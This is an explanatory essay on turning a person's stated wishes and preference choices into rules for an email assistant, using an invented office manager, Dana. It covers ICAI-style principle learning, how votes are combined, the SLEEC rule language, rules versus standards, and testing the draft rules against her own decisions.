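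Some expressed preferences would make bad rules. On LMArena, a website where people compare AI answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the other answer was often toxic. A drafter who turned every strong preference into a rule would tell the assistant to stop refusing. Movva and colleagues instead changed the labels on the harmful examples, which made a reward model safer without reducing its general performance.

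The method needs far more choices than one person can make. But once it has learned the features, a few choices are enough to estimate how much each feature matters to a person. Movva and colleagues found that these estimates improved their predictions. An email company could learn the features from many users and then estimate Dana's weights from a short session.

### From rules to a prompt

Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, turn a brief instruction and about 20 choices into a prompt for the assistant. They adapt ICAI in three ways. They test each principle with the two texts in both orders and average the results. They rank principles by both accuracy and how often they apply. Finally, a model rewrites the selected principles as a paragraph describing how the assistant behaves, instead of leaving them as a list as ICAI does.

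They compared the prompt with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model's weights to fit people's choices. DPO used about 1,000 pairs. Another model judged the replies and preferred those written with the prompt 69% of the time on average across seven datasets. However, the judge was far from reliable, picking the right reply only 60% to 70% of the time in a check against known choices.

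The method did worst on general requests for help, where people's preferences vary too much from task to task to fit a short list. By one measure, the prompt scored 0.55 on these requests, barely above chance, while DPO scored 0.70. The principles also predicted choices less well than the averages suggest, since in two of five datasets a judge picked the preferred text more often without them.

More choices did not reliably improve the prompt. The average result barely changed between 10 and 50 choices, but individual results varied widely. On one dataset, the prompt beat DPO in 93% of comparisons with 20 choices and 27% with 30. Anyone drafting rules from 20 choices should therefore repeat the process with a different 20 and keep only the rules that appear both times.

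The wording made a large difference too. With randomly chosen pairs, the paragraph beat DPO in 70% of comparisons, while a plain list of the same principles beat it in 47%. But the list did better than the paragraph when the pairs were close in quality. A paragraph is also harder for Dana to check and edit, so she could keep the numbered list as the official version and let a model write a new paragraph from it whenever a rule changes.

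### Three faulty rules for Dana

Dana's interview has produced five choices. The example is invented, and the last choice is new.

| Situation | Dana picked | Dana rejected |
|---|---|---|
| An angry client | "I'm sorry this has gone wrong" | "We apologise for any inconvenience caused" |
| Tom is ill and has told the client | "Tom is off sick today" | "Tom can't make it today" |
| Ruth is ill and has told no clients | "Ruth can't make it today" | "Ruth is off sick today" |
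| A client waiting for an answer | "Thanks for waiting, I'm on it now", after three hours | "We are dealing with your enquiry", after one hour |
| A supplier who is late | "When can I expect the chairs?" | "We would be grateful for an update on our order" |

Suppose a model reads the interview and these choices, and drafts three rules:

1. If a client asks for a price on a Friday afternoon and Dana is away until Monday, reply that a price will follow, without naming a day.
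2. Never mention a colleague's health in an email.
3. Write "I", never "we".

The rule about prices restates Dana's answer about a case the interviewer invented, and it applies to almost nothing else. Elsewhere in the interview, Dana also wanted an acknowledgement for an ordinary question on a Wednesday. So she wants one whenever she can't answer the client within a day, regardless of the day of the week or whether the question is about prices.

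The rule about health goes too far. Dana said "Clients shouldn't hear about that at all", but the draft doesn't mention clients. It would stop the assistant from sending a sick note to payroll or asking Ruth if she is feeling better. It also contradicts Dana's choice about Tom, so the drafter has some warning that the rule is wrong. But none of the choices involves payroll, so the drafter can find that mistake only by comparing the rule with Dana's exact words or by asking about a new case.

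The rule about "I" is the most misleading, because it fits by accident. It applies to three of the five choices and predicts all three correctly. But Dana asked for an acknowledgement that says "we've seen it", which this rule would forbid. The replies she rejected used "we" but were also stiff and formal, so her choices don't show whether she disliked the "we" or the formality. The interviewer needs to offer a pair that separates the two, such as "We've got your message" and "I acknowledge receipt of your correspondence". If she picks the one with "we", the rule is wrong.

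ICAI's scoring would rank the accidental rule first, with three correct votes and no incorrect ones. The health rule has one of each, so it scores zero, and the rule about Friday prices is not relevant to any of the choices. After revision, the health rule would score one and the acknowledgement rule would still score zero, although both are among the things Dana feels most strongly about.

Accidental fits are common when there are many possible rules and few choices. A rule that has nothing to do with Dana's preferences still has a one in eight chance of getting three choices right. If a model proposes 20 such rules, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets all three right is 93%. With nine relevant choices per rule, the chance of a perfect fit falls to about 4%. These numbers are a rough guide, because real candidate rules are neither independent nor entirely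 unrelated to her preferences. Still, five choices are clearly too few to confirm a rule.

Dana picks "We've got your message", and the drafter revises all three rules:

| First draft | Revised draft | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Friday price rule | If a client writes and Dana can't answer within a day, send a short acknowledgement with no price and no date. | Her answers about Friday and Wednesday |
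| The health rule | In a message to a client, do not mention a colleague's health unless that colleague has already told the client. | Her stated wish, and the choices about Tom and Ruth |
| The "I" rule | Use plain, everyday wording, as in "I'm sorry this has gone wrong". | Four choices between drafts, including the new one |

These are still candidate rules, and the first needs an exception for clients who mention a lawyer. The last column shows Dana what each rule is based on, and shows the drafter which rule to reconsider if she later withdraws an answer. The word "plain" leaves a lot to the assistant's judgement, so the rule includes an example from the replies Dana chose.

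### Where to start

Conversation is the better starting point when there are few past cases to learn from, or when a mistake would be serious but rare. It also suits permissions and rankings, which people can state directly. Dana explained in one sentence what should happen when a client mentions a lawyer, which her choices might never have revealed.

Choices are the better starting point for things people find hard to describe, especially tone. Jin and colleagues found that interviewing models also tend to leave style out. Starting from choices also makes sense when the person has already made many of them, provided the options differed in ways that matter. Dana's sent mail records what she wrote but not the replies she decided against, so the drafter would have to create alternatives and ask her to compare them.

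For most people in Dana's position, it is best to begin with a conversation, then use choices to check and refine the rules drafted from it. The interview provides the first draft and suggests which differences to test. The drafter can then write pairs of replies that differ in only one of those ways and ask Dana to choose between them before she sees the rule. None of these methods combines a full interview with choices in this way, though spec learning comes closest, with a brief written instruction in place of the interview. The recommended order is therefore a judgement rather than an experimental result.

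## Writing exceptions, settling conflicts and fixing how rules combine

Suppose the angry client from Dana's invented interview is again invoiced twice while Dana is away for the weekend, and this time he writes that he will talk to his lawyer. The assistant can send "I'm sorry this has gone wrong. We've got your message" (output A) or hold the client's message until Dana has read it (output B). Three candidate rules apply.

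| Candidate rule (invented) | Output it favours |
|---|---|
| If a client writes and Dana can't answer within a day, send a short acknowledgement. | A |
| Never leave an angry client without a reply over a weekend. | A |
| If a client mentions a lawyer, send nothing until Dana has read the message. | B |

The drafter wrote the weekend rule from Dana's story about the client's first complaint and never removed it. The list doesn't specify whether the executor should count the rules or rank them. An executor that counts them as votes picks A by two to one, but one that follows the most important applicable rule picks B, which is what Dana asked for.

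### How much the executor matters

Clifford and colleagues measured how often this choice changes the result. They divide methods such as ICAI, which drafts principles from people's choices, into three roles. One language model, the discoverer, proposes the principles. For each pair of answers, another model, the annotator, casts one vote under each principle that applies. The executor then decides.

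They compared five executors. A language-model judge reads the whole list of principles and both answers, then picks an answer. Majority vote counts the annotator's votes. Priority vote follows whichever applicable principle was most accurate on the training choices. A decision tree checks the votes one after another, like a flowchart, and LightGBM combines many small trees. The tests covered three datasets of human choices (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) and six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4-mini, with 30 principles on each list. In the results below, the original principles come from ICAI and the refined ones from ICAI+. Accuracy is the share of people's held-out choices that the executor reproduced.

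| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with the judge, original | Agreement with the judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

The judge often disagreed with the majority vote but gained little accuracy by doing so. With the original principles, they disagreed on about 27 of every 100 pairs. Each pair has only two answers, so in every disagreement either the judge or the vote matched the person's choice. The judge was 3.8 points more accurate, which implies that it was right in about 15 of those 27 cases and the vote in about 11. With the refined principles, they disagreed on about 22 of every 100 pairs, and each was right in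 about half of those.

It is also hard to tell why the judge departed from the count. Clifford and colleagues point out that a judge can decide which principles matter and fill any gaps with its own preferences. When it does, some of the system's accuracy comes from the judge rather than the list. So if Dana's assistant handles her email well with such a judge, that is only weak evidence that her written rules are complete.

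### Counting suits evidence, ranking suits commands

Counting votes makes sense when the principles come from choices, because each principle is weak evidence about what the person would pick, and several pieces of weak evidence are better than one. If three independent principles each match Dana's choice 65% of the time, a majority of them matches it 72% of the time. Real principles overlap, so the gain is smaller. Adding more principles can also make the vote less accurate, as happened on Chatbot Arena beyond 20 to 30 principles, because weaker ones began to outvote better ones.

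Dana's rule about lawyers is different because she gave it as a command, so no number of votes for a quick reply should override it. The priority vote in the experiment would not protect it either, because it ranks principles by how well they predicted past choices, and none of Dana's choices involved a lawyer. Her ranking has to come from what she said about importance. Priority vote did no better than majority vote in these tests, but we can infer little from that about a list that contains absolute rules.

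Counting rules also gives undue weight to a wish expressed in near-duplicate rules. The acknowledgement rule and the weekend rule reflect much the same wish, and the executor counted it twice. Under a ranking, adding a rule below the lawyer rule would not change the result in this case.

A ranking is easier to write out and check as well. Suppose 29 rules each favour one of two outputs. A flowchart that follows a ranking needs only 59 endpoints, even if some rules don't apply. A flowchart that reproduces an exact majority needs at least 16,384. It can stop at "A" only after finding 15 rules in favour of A, since otherwise the unchecked rules could reverse the result. At most 14 rules are then unchecked, so each endpoint covers at most $2^{14}$ of the $2^{28}$ voting patterns that A wins, and

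$$\frac{2^{28}}{2^{14}}=2^{14}=16{,}384$$

Majority voting can still be explained with a short instruction, "count the votes", however large its flowchart is. But the flowchart's size helps explain why the decision trees did poorly in the experiment. Researchers have to keep such trees small, so each tree can check only a few principles before reaching a decision.

### Refining a principle mostly means adding exceptions

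ICAI+ tries each candidate principle on up to 100 labelled pairs. It discards candidates that apply to too few pairs, usually fewer than 2% or 4%, and those that match fewer than about 55% of people's choices. If a candidate matches between 55% and 65%, a model rewrites it using examples of the candidate's successes and failures. The new version then goes through the same test.

Filtering by coverage, the share of cases a rule applies to, removes principles that fit by accident. In one run of the original method, using DeepSeek on AlpacaEval, the median principle on the list applied to only 0.4% of the training pairs, about two of 520. Median accuracy was 100% on the training pairs but 60% on new pairs.

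The rewriting step is meant to add conditions and exceptions. The original method produced principles such as preferring the answer with more specific hashtags. One rewritten principle is to prefer concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". When Clifford and colleagues took a majority vote of ten principles at a time, rewritten principles did better than ones that had only passed the filter.

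Refinement raised the accuracy of majority vote by 3.9 points and that of the judge by only 1.0, probably because the judge had already been supplying some of the missing exceptions. Once an exception is in the text, a simple count like majority vote can use it too. So it is useful to write exceptions down even when a capable model could infer them, because Dana may later want a simpler executor that she can check.

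ICAI+ would not suit her because it needs far more choices than she has made. For a single person, the drafter can instead find the exceptions by asking for counterexamples, as the interviewer did.

### The same rule, read by different models

Two models may also apply the same rule differently, which introduces variation before any votes are combined. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six models and had every model apply all 60. On the original principles, two models agreed 82.8% of the time about whether a principle applied to a pair of answers. When both marked it as applicable, they agreed 72.2% of the time about which answer it favoured. After refinement, agreement about whether a principle applied fell to 80.9%, while agreement about the favoured answer rose slightly to 73.0%. The refined principles were clearer but also more complicated, and the smallest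 model, GPT-5.4-nano, accounted for much of the fall.

However, when the same model applied the same principles again, it gave the same vote only 80.5% of the time. So of the 28 points of disagreement between models, about 20 would probably have appeared without changing the model. The researchers are right that models differ in how they read a principle, but inconsistency within each model seems to be the larger problem. The researchers may have made it worse by instructing the annotator to be decisive and to choose the better fit when uncertain. Many votes must have been close calls about principles that barely applied.

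As Findeis and colleagues warned, different lists of rules can fit the same choices equally well, and different models do draft different lists. On PRISM, DeepSeek's list matched 65.7% of held-out choices and GPT-4o-mini's matched 66.0%. DeepSeek's list included rules about showing an understanding of the user's concern and covering more areas of conflict, while GPT-4o-mini's included rules about inviting further discussion and giving practical advice about cash flow.

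Another company's assistant may therefore apply Dana's rules differently, especially "plain, everyday wording." The file with her rules should name the model and executor she approved them with, and a change to either is a reason to check the decisions again.

### A restricted language for rules

Writing rules in a language with a fixed grammar leaves the executor less to decide. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a process built around such a language, called SLEEC after the initials of the five kinds of norm. Developers list what the agent can perceive and do, draft rules with the people concerned, check the rules for logical problems, build them into the agent, and verify that the finished design obeys them. If any stage fails, they return to an earlier one, and if that doesn't help,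 they cancel the agent.

The running example is a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It brings ingredients for a pasta dish, and it can call for help after a fall. To get from an abstract value to a rule, the drafter takes three steps:

- A principle states the value, such as respect for the user's autonomy.
- A proxy is something concrete that stands in for the principle. Here it is whether the user assents to a call for help.
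- A capability is what the agent uses to detect or carry out the proxy, in this case voice recognition.

The last step, naming a capability, exposes rules that an agent could never follow. Dana's list, an invented example, forbids mentioning a colleague's health to a client unless the colleague has already told them. The principle is discretion, and the proxy is what the client already knows. The assistant could search the colleague's emails to that client, but it would miss anything the colleague said on the phone. The rule therefore needs a default, which is to leave the colleague's health out if the search finds nothing.

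A rule in the language has this form:

```
when TRIGGER and GUARD then RESPONSE within TIME
unless CONDITION then OTHER RESPONSE
```

The trigger is an event, such as a message arriving. The guard is a further fact that the agent checks. Both the guard and the time limit are optional. The "unless" line is a defeater, a condition that cancels or replaces what the rule otherwise requires. One of the robot's rules is "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". A rule can have several defeaters, and their order matters because the outermost one takes precedence when more than one is true.

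Dana's acknowledgement rule might look like this:

```
when ClientWrites and danaAwayForADay then SendAcknowledgement within 24 hours
unless clientMentionsLawyer then HoldForDana
```

The final "then HoldForDana" is essential because a defeater with no response of its own only stops the rule from applying. Without it, the assistant would no longer have to acknowledge the message, but this rule would not stop it from sending some other reply. The ordinary English instruction "acknowledge client messages, except when they mention a lawyer" leaves the same gap, and a reader could easily miss it.

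### Four checks on a set of rules

A fixed grammar lets software check for problems that people miss when they read rules one at a time. Calinescu and colleagues describe checks for four such problems.

| Problem | Meaning | Example from Dana's list (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | No agent could always obey both rules | The weekend rule requires a reply to the angry client, and the lawyer rule forbids one. |
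| Redundancy | Obeying one rule always means obeying the other | If the assistant acknowledges every client message within a day, it has already obeyed the weekend rule. |
| Insufficiency | The agent can obey every rule and still do something people want to prevent | The assistant puts a price in an ordinary reply. Only the acknowledgement rule mentions prices. |
| Over-restriction | The rules prevent something the agent needs to be able to do | One client is a law firm. Every message from it mentions a lawyer, so it never gets an acknowledgement. |

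One program translates the rules into a timed model and searches pairs of them for conflicts and redundancy. Another translates the whole set into logic and can also look for insufficiency and over-restriction, by comparing the rules with a list of harms to avoid and a list of things the agent must be able to do. People have to write both lists, so if nobody thought to include prices, the program would not report that they were missing.

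The drafter should deal with redundant rules before adding exceptions. The weekend rule is redundant but harmless as long as the acknowledgement rule has no exception. If the drafter adds an exception for lawyers to the acknowledgement rule alone, the weekend rule still requires a reply to the angry client, so the two rules conflict.

#### The smoke alarm and the fall

The robot's rules can conflict, depending on timing. After a smoke alarm, the robot must call emergency support within 2 minutes. After a fall, it must normally call within 4 minutes, but if the user does not assent, it must not call for *P* minutes.

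Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and doesn't assent, and the alarm sounds at minute *t*. The ban lasts until minute *P*, and the deadline for the call is minute *t* + 2. The robot cannot obey both rules if the deadline arrives before the ban has ended:

$$t+2\le P,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad t\le P-2$$

The published example is inconsistent about *P*. The ban lasts 4 minutes in the list of rules but 3 minutes in the explanation, where the conflict can occur at any time in the three minutes after the fall. The formula gives a shorter period with either value.

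| Length of the ban | The rules clash if the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | within 2 minutes of the fall |
| 3 minutes | within 1 minute of the fall |
| 1 minute | never |

For example, if the ban lasts 4 minutes and the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can wait until the ban ends and still call before minute 5. The conflict exists with either value of *P*, and the proposed 1-minute ban removes it. The calculation assumes that the fall comes first. If the alarm comes first and the robot delays its call, a fall can still leave it with a ban in force and a deadline about to pass, so it should call as soon as the alarm sounds.

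With the shorter ban, a user who falls and refuses help has that refusal protected for only one minute, even when there is no fire. A defeater that lifts the ban during a smoke alarm would leave the refusal in force the rest of the time. Calinescu and colleagues mention such a priority when they describe how the robot's software would work, but they don't include it in their revised rules. This leaves part of the decision to the executor, which the language was designed to prevent.

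Dana's conflict has no such number to adjust. The ban on replying to a client who mentions a lawyer lasts until she reads the message, which could take an hour or a fortnight. Any deadline for the acknowledgement could pass before then, so one rule has to take priority over the other.

#### The user who cannot answer

The second check revealed a worse fault in the robot's rules. They count a lack of assent as a refusal, and a person who is unconscious on the floor cannot assent, so the robot would not call for help when it was most needed. The solution is to apply the ban only if the user is responsive. To do this, the robot must gain the ability to ask "Are you okay?" and detect whether the user responds.

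An email assistant could easily make the same mistake. If it asks Dana whether to send a reply and she doesn't answer, she might be refusing or just on a plane. Her rules should define what the assistant does in each case and how long it waits before deciding that she is away.

#### What the checks leave out

An agent can still break rules that are consistent with each other, so the process also verifies the design. In one example, engineers let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The checking program finds a sequence in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot doesn't call until five minutes later. That breaks the four-minute limit, and the engineers can see which step caused the delay.

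All of this assumes that the agent recognises events correctly. The software can prove that the assistant will hold a message once `clientMentionsLawyer` is true, but not that the assistant will notice a mention of a lawyer in an attachment. The only evidence is a worked example, so it is unknown whether rules written this way produce better behaviour than a carefully worded prompt. For a list as short as Dana's, a drafter can do most of the checking by hand, taking each pair of rules (45 pairs for ten rules) and looking for a message that triggers both.

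### Precise rules and broad standards

An exception for messages from law firms would handle the law-firm client, but it would also let the assistant acknowledge a law firm's threat to sue. Dana's trigger, "if they mention a lawyer", was a stand-in for legal trouble, and the drafter could write that instead: "If a client seems to be considering legal action, send nothing until Dana has read the message." Dana's wording is a precise rule, which the assistant can apply by looking for certain facts. The new wording is a standard, which states the concern and leaves the assistant to judge whether a case falls under it.

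Lawyers have long faced this choice. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares AI systems with judges, who also have to apply general language to cases its writers didn't foresee. He draws on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who argued that a rule has a core of clear meaning and a fringe where its meaning is uncertain. "No vehicles in the park" plainly covers a car, but perhaps not a child's scooter. More definitions can shrink the fringe but can't remove it, because their words need interpreting too.

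A standard handles unexpected cases better than a rule but is less predictable. Caputo describes an experiment at Anthropic with a single broad principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity. A model that used it was better at detecting harmful content than one trained on human feedback. More specific principles gave the researchers finer control over particular behaviours. With the broad principle, the model's interpretation of "good for humanity" also depended on whatever its training data contained. Bai and colleagues' principle about a wise and polite person has the same weakness.

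When a problem is serious but rare, the choice between a precise rule and a standard can depend on how many mistakes each would cause. In a hypothetical year, 40 client messages contain words such as "lawyer", "solicitor" or "court", and 4 of them are real threats. A rule that holds all 40 delays 36 messages unnecessarily and misses none of the 4 threats. A model that applies the standard and correctly judges 90% of the threats and 90% of the other messages would delay about 4 messages unnecessarily but miss a threat every two or three years. The precise rule is better if one missed threat is worse for Dana than about 81 needless delays. She said she wanted no mistakes about lawyers, which suggests the precise rule, but she should hear these numbers before she decides. She should also know that the rule would miss threats that use none of its listed words, such as "you'll be hearing from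 us formally".

#### Using decided cases to explain a standard

Examples make a standard more predictable. Caputo recommends that developers attach decided cases to the principles in an AI system's constitution, much as earlier judgments give meaning to a statute. The cases should be varied, and some should involve two conflicting principles.

Examples alone are ambiguous, however. Hart described a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell whether the lesson is about hats, about churches, or about which hand to use. Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar Caputo discusses, argues more generally that any two cases are alike in countless ways, so an example helps only if the reader knows which similarities matter.

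Dana's wording rule shows why both parts are needed. Its only example was "I'm sorry this has gone wrong", which a model might take as a reason to avoid "we". A better entry would state the standard and follow it with cases that differ in one respect:

> Use everyday wording. "We've got your message" is fine, but "I acknowledge receipt of your correspondence" is too stiff, even though it uses "I".

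Caputo uses an analogy with law to argue for combining principles with examples, and he says experiments are still needed. He also suggests a single AI model might apply a principle more consistently than a group of human reviewers. That may be true, but the 80.5% self-agreement that Clifford and colleagues measured is not encouraging. Courts also publish their reasons and hear appeals, whereas a language model may judge one of Dana's drafts without explaining why.

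#### Which form suits which wish

Precise rules work best when a mistake would be serious and the assistant can easily detect the relevant facts. Standards work better when the right answer varies with the situation and a single mistake does little harm. These criteria divide Dana's wishes as follows.

| Dana's wish (invented) | Suitable form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hold messages that mention a lawyer | Precise rule with a long list of trigger words | A missed threat is far worse than a delay. |
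| Acknowledge clients within a day, with no price and no date | Precise rule | Software can check the time and look for figures. |
| Let no price go out without her approval | Precise rule, with a block in the mail software | The relevant fact is easy to detect, and a wrong price is costly. |
| Keep colleagues' health from clients | Precise prohibition, with a standard for what counts as health information | "Ruth is at the hospital" gives it away without naming an illness. |
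| Use plain wording | Standard with examples | No list of words could define it. |
| Be as warm as each client expects | Standard with examples for each client | It depends on a relationship that changes. |

The health rule needs both forms, because whether a message is going to a client is a simple fact, but a model has to judge whether "Ruth needs to take things easy" reveals too much. If the assistant is unsure, the prohibition should take priority, because leaving out a colleague's whereabouts rarely does any harm.

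### Deciding how Dana's rules combine

The drafter can settle a conflict between rules by writing an exception into one of them or by ranking them. An exception is easy to understand for someone reading only that rule, but it settles only that conflict. If the drafter later adds a rule that the assistant must confirm every meeting request, that rule would need its own exception for lawyers, whereas a ranking would cover it automatically. General commands such as the lawyer rule therefore belong in a ranking, but an exception that concerns only one rule, such as a colleague having already told the client, belongs in that rule.

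Caputo calls for something similar in AI constitutions, namely higher-level principles that decide what happens when others clash. His model is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that political decisions should usually respect the majority's opinion, but that this requirement weakens or disappears when serious constitutional rights are at stake. Dana's version can be much simpler:

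1. Rule out every action that a prohibition forbids. No message goes to a client who has mentioned a lawyer until Dana has read what the client wrote, no price goes out without her approval, and no client learns about a colleague's health unless the colleague has told them.
2. If a rule requires the assistant to send something, choose from the actions that are left.
3. If several drafts are left, choose the one that best fits the standards for wording and tone.
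4. If no rule applies, or two rules at the same level conflict, show Dana the message and do nothing else.

Counting is reasonable at step 3, where each standard is modest evidence about which draft Dana would like, but it should not be used at step 1. This combination is a judgement based on the difference between commands and evidence, and no experiment has tested it.

The steps settle both cases without a model weighing one wish against another. In the opening case, step 1 rules out the apology, so the assistant holds the message regardless of the other two rules. On the earlier Friday when a client asked for a price, step 1 rules out any reply with a figure in it but allows the acknowledgement, which step 2 requires.

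A strict order can also go wrong. Suppose a client writes, "My lawyer's office has flooded, so can we meet at yours at three?" The assistant holds the message, and the client arrives to find nobody expecting her. This happens because a prohibition outweighs any gain at the lower steps, however small the risk it prevents. Dana could accept an occasional failure like this, or ask for an urgent text whenever the assistant holds something, which would reduce the harm without weakening the rule.

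The drafter can look for other weak points by running Dana's old messages through two executors or two models and listing the cases where the decisions differ. Clifford and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to find principles that need revision. If one model treats "my sister, who's a solicitor, says hello" as a mention of a lawyer and another does not, only Dana can say whether it should count.

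## Testing the draft rules against the person's own judgement

Running old messages through two executors shows where the draft rules are unclear. It can't show whether the rules are right, because both executors might make the same decision when Dana, the invented office manager, would make a different one. To find out, the drafter needs her decisions on held-out cases.

### Running the test

The drafter collects 40 messages from Dana's old mail, leaving out any that came up in the interview and any from the same threads. Twenty-four are a random sample. The other 16 are messages of rare kinds or kinds where a mistake would be serious, such as legal threats, requests for prices and questions about absent colleagues. A random sample of 40 would probably contain no legal threats. If her mail has too few examples, the drafter can write some, although invented threats tend to be more obvious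 than real ones.

Each message comes with a proposed reply, and Dana decides whether the assistant should send it or hold it for her. She doesn't see the rules or the assistant's decision, because if she saw the rules she might apply them instead of judging the message. The drafter then gives the same messages to the model and executor that the assistant will use, since different executors can reach different decisions from the same rules.

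Another useful check is whether the executor responds to the rules. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for judging answers in 1,000 medical conversations and left the answers unchanged. If the judge had followed the criteria, its verdicts should have reversed too, but they did so in only 17% of cases for one set of answers and 32% for the other. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, so faulty reversals may explain some of the unchanged verdicts. Dana's drafter can run the same test by changing "hold" to "send" in one rule and seeing whether the decisions change.

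### Two baselines

A good score may have little to do with the rules, so the drafter runs the test twice more without them. In one run, the model gets only Dana's original request, "Handle my email, but don't embarrass me." In the other, it gets the request and the raw interview transcript.

The first comparison matters because bad rules can be worse than none. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, had a model choose the better of two answers, with or without a checklist written by a language model. One model, based on Qwen3-8B, chose correctly about 61% of the time with no checklist, 75% with a good one and 49% with a poor one. GPT-5 had graded the checklists partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so the grading itself accounts for some of that gap. Checklists picked at random made almost no difference.

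Suppose Dana's rules agree with her on 34 of the 40 messages, the transcript on 33 and the bare request on 26. All three methods were tested on the same messages, so any two can be compared on the messages where exactly one of them was right. The rules and the bare request differed in this way on ten messages, and the rules were right on nine. If neither method were better, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The rules and the transcript differed on seven messages, and the rules were right on four, which is almost no evidence that either is better. Dana can still keep the rules, since they are easier for her to read and edit than the transcript.

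### What 34 out of 40 means

Agreement on 34 of 40 messages is 85%, but a different 40 would have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. With $\hat p$ as the observed share, *n* as the number of messages and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

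For Dana, the range is 71% to 93%. A revised list that scored 36 out of 40 (90%) on new messages would fall within that range, so it would not be clearly better.

The interval also describes a mix of messages like the one in the test, which has far more difficult ones than her inbox does. Suppose the rules matched her on 22 of the 24 ordinary messages and 12 of the 16 difficult ones. If difficult messages make up a tenth of her real mail, the estimate for her inbox is

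$$0.9\times\tfrac{22}{24}+0.1\times\tfrac{12}{16}=0.90$$

#### Dana's own mistakes

Even perfect rules would not score 100%, because Dana will sometimes misread a message or press the wrong button. To estimate how often, the drafter shows her 20 of the messages again a few days later, in a new order and with her earlier answers hidden. Suppose she gives the same answer to 18 of them, or 90%. If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, and her slips are independent, she repeats herself whenever both answers are right or both are wrong:

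$$(1-e)^2+e^2=0.90,\qquad e\approx 0.053$$

Each answer is therefore wrong about 5% of the time, so perfect rules would agree with her recorded answers about 95% of the time. This is higher than her 90% repeat rate because slips in either session can lower the repeat rate, while a comparison with the rules is affected by slips in only one session. By the same reasoning, rules that agree with her recorded answers 85% of the time would match her considered judgement about 89% of the time.

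Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate. The interval for 18 out of 20 is 70% to 97%, so the ceiling could be between about 82% and 99%. If Dana tends to repeat her slips, the true ceiling is lower than the formula suggests.

Real people can be much less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI answers to their own past questions, where only one answer in each pair used personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged some pairs again and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

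Dana's formula gives a ceiling of about 85% for predicting strong preferences. The researchers' reward model predicted 72.8% of these preferences correctly, which is about 12 points below the ceiling and 27 below 100%. The ceiling is approximate because it is based on only 46 comparisons and participants could also call the two answers equal. A language model that saw the personal information but wasn't trained on people's choices predicted 59.6% correctly, so asking a model to judge in Dana's place would be a poor substitute for asking her.

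### Sorting the disagreements

The six disagreements are more useful than the score. For each one, the drafter later shows Dana the message again without revealing either decision. If she agrees with the assistant this time, her first answer was probably a slip. If she gives the same answer again, the drafter checks what the rules require. If they already require what she wants, the executor has misapplied them. Otherwise, the rules need work or her standard has changed.

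| Message and proposed reply (invented) | Assistant | Dana | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client writes "you'll be hearing from us formally", and the reply acknowledges it | Send | Hold | The rule's list of trigger words has a gap. |
| A client mentions that his sister, a solicitor, says hello | Hold | Send | The rule is too broad. |
| The reply tells a client that Ruth "needs to take things easy" | Send | Hold | The executor did not recognise health information. |
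| A supplier confirms a delivery time | Send | Hold | A slip. She chooses "send" the second time. |
| The reply to a client includes a price | Hold | Send | A slip. She had not noticed the price. |
| The reply is the third acknowledgement to one client in a day | Send | Hold | Her standard changed during the test. |

Dana's two slips are about what her error rate predicts for 40 answers. The drafter should not raise the score to 36 to correct for them, since a slip can also make a wrong decision by the assistant look right. Rechecking only the disagreements would miss slips of that kind, so the recheck should include some messages where Dana and the assistant agreed.

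A genuine disagreement does not always require a rule change. Dana may, for example, accept a needless delay like the one over the solicitor's greeting. Once the drafter has used a message to change a rule, that message is no longer a held-out case, so the next test needs new ones.

### One error that matters more than the average

The 85% score gives the missed legal threat the same weight as the solicitor's greeting. A list that agreed with Dana on 39 of 40 messages would score 97.5%, but if its one error were a reply to a client about to sue, she would be right to prefer a list that delayed six harmless replies. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) wanted a separate tolerance for each criterion, because some failures are acceptable while other criteria "must absolutely pass". The drafter can apply this by reporting each of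 Dana's prohibitions separately and treating any breach as a failed test.

Passing is still weak evidence if few cases test the prohibition. Suppose the drafter fixes the list of trigger words, and the assistant then holds all five legal threats in a new test. An assistant that missed 45% of threats would still pass that test one time in 20. Ruling out a miss rate above 10% with 95% confidence would take 29 threats in a row without a miss. Dana receives about four threats a year, so the test cannot establish that the rule is safe. This is another reason to send her an urgent text whenever a message looks at all doubtful.

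### Standards that change during grading

Dana rejected the third acknowledgement on the 31st message of the test. On the ninth, she had approved a second acknowledgement to another client. She may have decided that repeated acknowledgements look automatic only after seeing a few. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, where grading outputs changes the criteria that people need for grading them.

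In one study, nine people who build products with language models used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and turns them into automatic checks. The answers they were checking came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had picked out the well-known people and organisations in 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to grade its answers as good or bad and settle on a set of checks, thinking aloud as they worked.

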